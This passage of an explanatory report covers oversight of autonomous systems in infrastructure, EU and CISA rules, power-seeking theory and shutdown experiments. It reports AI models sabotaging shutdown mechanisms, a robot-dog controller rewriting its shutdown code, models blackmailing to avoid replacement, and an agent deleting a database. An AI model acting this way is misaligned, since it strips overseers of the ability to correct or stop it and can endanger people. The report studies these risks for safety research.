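|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Take no routine part, while the system stays within preset limits | Balancing loads on a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring service after a failure |
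| Human in command | Set the goals, the limits and the point at which people must step in | Large failures and crises |

An operator can use several modes at once. For robots that inspect power lines and pipelines, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a human on or in the loop, and a human in command during a large outage. For hospital robots, they recommend a human in the loop by default.

People would keep authority over strategic and high-consequence decisions. But the modes don't determine who is legally responsible for harm, and Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomy can blur responsibility among designers, operators and owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning accountability to specific roles before anything goes wrong.

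Sharma and Pursiainen propose a conceptual framework but don't test it. The framework also has trouble with fast cascades, which fit the first row of the table because people are too slow and the last row because they are crises. In a case like Spain's, people could be in command only by setting limits beforehand and directing the recovery afterwards. Switching modes during a crisis would also create a handover problem like the one with driverless cars, so Sharma and Pursiainen call for simulation training and regular exercises.

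### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these ideas compulsory. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act doesn't ban full automation of such systems. But it requires that people can oversee them and, where relevant, that the systems have built-in limits they can't override. Makers must also document the systems, monitor them after sale and report incidents.

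Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the first of them covers critical infrastructure:

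| Type of system | Date for the high-risk rules |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, including critical infrastructure | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| AI built into machinery | The European Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |

The last row matters for robots that count as machinery. Most of the AI Act will no longer apply to them directly, and the Machinery Regulation will contain the equivalent requirements. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should then need one safety assessment rather than possibly two. EUROGIP adds that the actual level of protection will depend on detailed rules that the Commission has yet to adopt.

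A manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date is also exempt from the new duties for that model until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from redesigning proven equipment, but it may discourage them from making changes that would improve safety.

Official guidance on AI in industrial control systems exists but is voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. The guidance states that humans remain responsible for physical safety. It advises operators to test AI away from live equipment first, keep a backup of a known good state, and set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. It favors having the control network send data out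 without giving the AI lasting access, so that the AI does not become a permanent way into the network. It urges particular caution when AI directly changes how equipment runs, because problems can grow before operators notice them.

### What the protection costs

Many of these measures make a machine less useful. The delivery robot has to drive more slowly, an agent with narrow permissions can't fix a problem outside its assigned area, and useful updates take longer to reach a fleet.

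False alarms are another drawback. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, each robot stops unnecessarily about three times per shift, which adds up to about 290 stops across a fleet of 100 robots. If the whole fleet meets one real hazard per shift, more than 99% of its alarms are false, and staff will probably start to ignore them. CISA warns that such errors distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime. Qin and colleagues accepted a lower detection rate partly to avoid false alarms. But when they varied their monitor's sensitivity, they reported only how many more violations it caught, not how many false alarms it would cause.

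A monitor also needs a safe state to switch to, and stopping isn't always safe. Waymo's stopped taxis blocked streets, and the Spanish power plants that disconnected to protect their equipment made the blackout worse. The delivery robot might brake for a person and stop in the fire-exit doorway. Its simple controller could move it out of the way, but the controller would then have to detect where people are, which would make it harder to verify. Moving can also be the wrong choice, as it was for the Cruise taxi after its crash.

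The supervising software can fail too. If it crashes, the system designed by Qin and colleagues halts every action, which they acknowledge could cause failures when time is short. A controller that keeps a power grid stable can't simply stop, so operators may need to keep an older control system ready to take over and retain staff who still know how to run it.

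## Whether these failures could become catastrophic

The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 each affected about 50 million people, but engineers restored power within hours or days. Some AI researchers worry about catastrophes that would kill far more people, or that people could never recover from.

These failures might become catastrophic in two ways. A very capable system might gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because both would help it reach its end goal. Even if no system seeks power, unreliable automation might cause a disaster in infrastructure, or so many smaller failures that people can't repair the damage in time.

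### Means that help with almost any goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the power-seeking argument with a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has no built-in survival instinct, but it can't fetch coffee while switched off, so the plan most likely to succeed may include disabling its off switch. Staying on is then an instrumental subgoal, something a system pursues only because it helps achieve the end goal.

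In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as protecting themselves, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized the claim. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) quotes his view that some subgoals are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The paper also cites Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that has to prove a mathematical conjecture and turns the planet into computers.

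The argument applies only if the system can predict that someone may switch it off, has a way to prevent this, and has no stronger reason in its goal and rules to allow it. The parcel robot doesn't meet these conditions, because its domain model contains no off switch, so even a perfect search couldn't find a plan that protects one. A language-model planner comes closer to meeting them, because it has learned about off switches from its training text.

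### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner and colleagues stated the argument mathematically. Their model has an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current state. A reward function assigns each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The researchers asked for what share of reward functions an optimal policy would avoid shutdown.

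Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off for good or stay on and settle in the kitchen, at the dock or on its charger. These four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the robot maximizes its average reward over the long run. Being off has the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible orders, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 1,000 other final states instead of three, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,001 orders.

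The proof swaps rewards between states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another final state makes shutdown worse than that state. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for at least half of the reward functions that such swaps can produce. The same reasoning applies whenever one choice leads to a copy of all the options that another choice offers, plus some more.

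They also define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − d)/d) · E[V_R(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V_R(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and E is the average over many reward functions. The number d, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the state of being off for good has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the robot can stay or move to one other place and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

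These results have several limits, most of which Turner and colleagues point out:

- The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize long-run average reward. In the paper's main example, an agent that counts only the next reward has no tendency to keep its options open.
- "Most" reward functions can mean barely more than half.
- In some worlds, gaining power is a detour, and most reward functions make it better to go straight to the goal.
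- The theorem doesn't show when an agent that seeks power would take it away from people.

### From the theorem to real systems

Some critics, including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, have suggested that people who fear power-seeking machines are attributing human instincts to them. The theorem is a good reply, because the tendency to seek power comes from how many outcomes each choice leaves open. It is a weaker reply to the objection that trained systems are never optimal and that nobody picks their rewards at random.

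Turner later tried to drop the assumption that agents choose optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that a similar counting argument works for any decision-making method that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a setting. This includes any method based on the expected utility of outcomes, even if it often leads to bad choices.

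But this still requires counting the possible settings, and the count can mislead. A robot that picked one of the four final states at random would also avoid shutdown three times out of four, without trying to survive. The danger would come from a robot that worked around obstacles to reach the state it preferred.

Designers also choose rewards deliberately. A delivery company can give its robot a high reward for switching off when someone presses the button. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The trouble people have had with underspecified goals gives this reply some support. Another gap in the argument is that a trained system may not pursue its reward at all. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* predicts power-seeking in learned policies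 only "insofar as" they optimize the reward they were trained on.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine Bostrom's claim in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that even a rational agent with randomly assigned desires would be biased towards keeping those desires, leaving less to chance, and choosing options that allow more choices later. He found no similar bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these results give at best weak support for the view that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

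The theorem therefore makes power-seeking a reasonable thing to test for, but gives no probability that any particular system will do it.

### What happened when people tried to switch models off

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave software agents a series of maths problems. Partway through, each agent saw a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could continue, sometimes even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

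Google DeepMind's interpretability team repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, the team reports that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown notice was the real puzzle. One investigator compares this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game may assume the warning is part of the game.

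When the team stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over the maths, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. The models also complied perfectly when told to shut down only after finishing. The team concludes that the test offers no compelling evidence of a drive to survive, although it doesn't rule one out. Palisade's researchers likewise attribute much of the behaviour to the models trying to finish the task.

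Commenters on the DeepMind post disagree about whether this should reassure anyone. One critic points out that a model that blocks its shutdown to finish a task is doing exactly what Russell's coffee robot does, and needs no survival instinct to do it. The investigator replies that if developers can set a model's goals in each session, they can also tell it that certain limits always come first. The critic doubts that developers can anticipate and forbid every harmful means. One clear instruction was enough to stop the model from blocking shutdown, which supports the investigator on that point, but it doesn't show that instructions would prevent harmful actions that nobody had thought to mention.

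Another experiment from 2025 is harder to explain as a conflict between tasks. Commenters quote Anthropic's finding that most of the models it tested in a simulated company resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even when they were given no explicit goal. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion that they were being tested.

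In Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, published in February 2026, a language model controlled a physical robot dog that had to patrol a room. When a person pressed a red button in the room to shut the dog down, the model could see this through the dog's camera. The model prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, for example by changing the code that handled shutdown. Telling the model to allow shutdown made this less common, but it still happened in some simulated trials.

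A result of 3 in only 10 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the experiment shows that the behaviour isn't confined to text puzzles. A robot that interferes with its off switch is dangerous whether or not it has misread its instructions, because a person may be pressing the button to prevent an injury.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes several related tests of software models. In some, models decide whether to replace a piece of software, and researchers then swap the roles to see whether a model favours itself. In others, models act to preserve a different model. The paper's own test makes a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper cautions that a preference for KEEP doesn't show that the model has a motive or intends to survive.

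### Disasters without a power-seeking system

An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. The first is decisive risk, in which the catastrophe is a single event, as people often imagine it. The paper quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". The second is accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold.

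Harms accumulate when they happen faster than people can repair them. Suppose a country has ten spare transformers and can build ten more a year. If failures destroy eight a year, all of them can be replaced. If failures destroy twelve a year, the spares run out after five years, and from then on some failures remain unrepaired, though no single year looks much worse than the one before. The losses would be even harder to reverse if the factories that build transformers relied on power from the transformers that had failed.

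A single accident could also be catastrophic if a fault shared by many controllers set off a cascade in tightly coupled infrastructure. Past cascades did limited harm partly because something outside them still worked, such as a neighbouring grid or data centres in another region. To cause a lasting collapse, an accident would probably also have to disable the means of recovery. The cascade models show how dependence between networks could make this possible, but no autonomous system has yet caused anything close to it.

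This route could therefore lead to catastrophe without the unusual abilities or hidden goals that power-seeking requires, but only if repairs, backups and human improvisation all fell short.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in roughly the same way each time, while a confused system should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to ask which kind of failure capable models are likely to have. They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and split its errors into two parts:

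error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For example, suppose two coding agents each pass half of a set of ten tests on average. The first always passes the same five, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. The second has a 50% chance of passing each test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average result on each test is 0.5. The target is 1, so its bias² is 0.25. Its variance is also 0.25, which is half of its total error, so its error-incoherence is 50%.

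The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. All of the tests were in software, and the models were from 2025 or earlier. Errors were less consistent on questions that led the models to reason longer or take more actions. To check whether harder questions alone explained this, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the errors in the longer attempts varied more.

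As Qwen3 models increased in size, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed about as varied, or became slightly more varied, on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

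When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. A robot can't average several attempts to carry a parcel downstairs, and many of its actions are irreversible.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but becomes distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't extend this conclusion to goals that people train for by mistake. They believe their tasks had no serious mistakes of that kind, and they worry that such mistakes would dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. The study is therefore weak evidence about a robot that blocks a fire exit every time because its goal omits the exit.

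### The dispute over the study

*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* objects that the measure gives only the proportion of error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has almost entirely inconsistent errors, but they are so small that it could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. In the replies, one of the hot mess paper's authors argues that this would still be better, because the model would be less likely to pursue the same unwanted goal across runs. That reply is reasonable if the error is measured against what people want, but it fails if the model behaves well during the test and differently later.

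The post also points out that bias can come from a lack of ability. The agent that always fails the same five tests may find them too hard, which nobody would call misalignment. One commenter notes that a good poker player deliberately varies its moves, and the measure could count this skill as incoherence.

Another criticism is that the paper selectively emphasizes cases where larger models were less consistent. The researchers defended their overall reading but conceded that some of their writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. They revised their blog post to say that the relationship between intelligence and consistency varies.

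Even their strongest result has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer choices seem plausible than a short one. The variation might then come from the questions and not from anything going wrong as a model reasons. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

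*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the result but argues that inconsistency has three causes. An agent may lose track of a warning it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh the considerations wrongly. One could test for the first by repeating the warning just before the decision, and for the second by giving the agent a way to ask questions. The author expects these two changes to prevent most failures but hasn't tested this. If the PocketOS agent guessed which database it was deleting, asking first could have prevented the deletion.

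### Why more reliable systems change the danger

Inconsistent errors make a long harmful plan less likely to succeed, but they also make accidents more likely. Suppose a harmful plan needs 1,000 steps in a row to go right, and mistakes are independent:

| Success per step | Chance of completing the harmful plan | Mistakes per 1,000 steps of ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 1 |
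| 99.99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A system that gets 99% of its steps right would almost certainly fail to achieve a harmful goal, and people would probably notice its failed attempts. But in ordinary work it makes ten mistakes every 1,000 steps, and one mistake in the wrong place can cause an accident. At 99.99%, accidents are 100 times rarer per step, but a harmful plan would usually succeed. If people then give such systems 100 times as much work, the total number of mistakes returns to what it was.

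Brittleness is therefore a poor safeguard, and agents are becoming less brittle as they complete longer tasks. A harmful plan can also succeed after a failed step if the agent adjusts. In AISI's tests, for example, one agent edited its earlier posts after someone challenged it.

A very capable system might not need to be especially coherent either. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes a suggestion by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI*, that the capability a system brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By this rule, a system with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effective capability of 30. The second system wastes much more effort but is still more than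 three times as effective.

### Where the experts part

Russell thinks it is a mistake to build machines that pursue a fixed goal with certainty. He would rather they remain unsure of what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the owner can tell which case it is and will stop a harmful action, letting the owner decide is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch alone. This advantage would disappear if the owner misjudged nearly half the cases, or if the robot were certain that the action was good.

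Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants developers to put more effort into AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. People could also use such a system to check agents' actions. Both men think that a sufficiently capable agent might prevent people from correcting it, so they want developers to solve this problem before building one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread gradually, with organisations wanting evidence of reliable work on minor tasks before handing over important decisions. They take accidents and misalignment seriously, but their main answer to catastrophic risk is to make society resilient, so that it can absorb failures and adapt. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent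 AI would make things much worse.

Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" doesn't mean predictable or easy to handle. Institutions will have to react quickly to effects nobody can foresee, and resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as sudden ones. Their view is therefore closer to the accumulative account of risk than the word "normal" might suggest.

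*AI is not normal technology* replies that some of the original essay's predictions have already proved false or soon will, and that the essay gives too little weight to biological threats. It also questions the focus on the most likely outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing a median outcome and don't put probabilities on their predictions. Gradual change could be the median outcome even if the chance of catastrophe were one in ten, which would be far too high for most people to accept.

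The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment that Bengio chaired, covers malfunctions and loss of control. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report treats autonomous systems as particularly risky because people can less easily step in and limit the damage. It also finds that AI systems have become better at operating autonomously and that the risk of losing control remains.

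Both sides accept that autonomous systems make mistakes and that people give them badly stated goals. They disagree about whether people will still be able to notice and correct serious failures once systems are much more capable. If so, people can learn from each failure, and resilience is a sensible strategy. But if one failure could permanently remove that ability, people would have no chance to learn from it.
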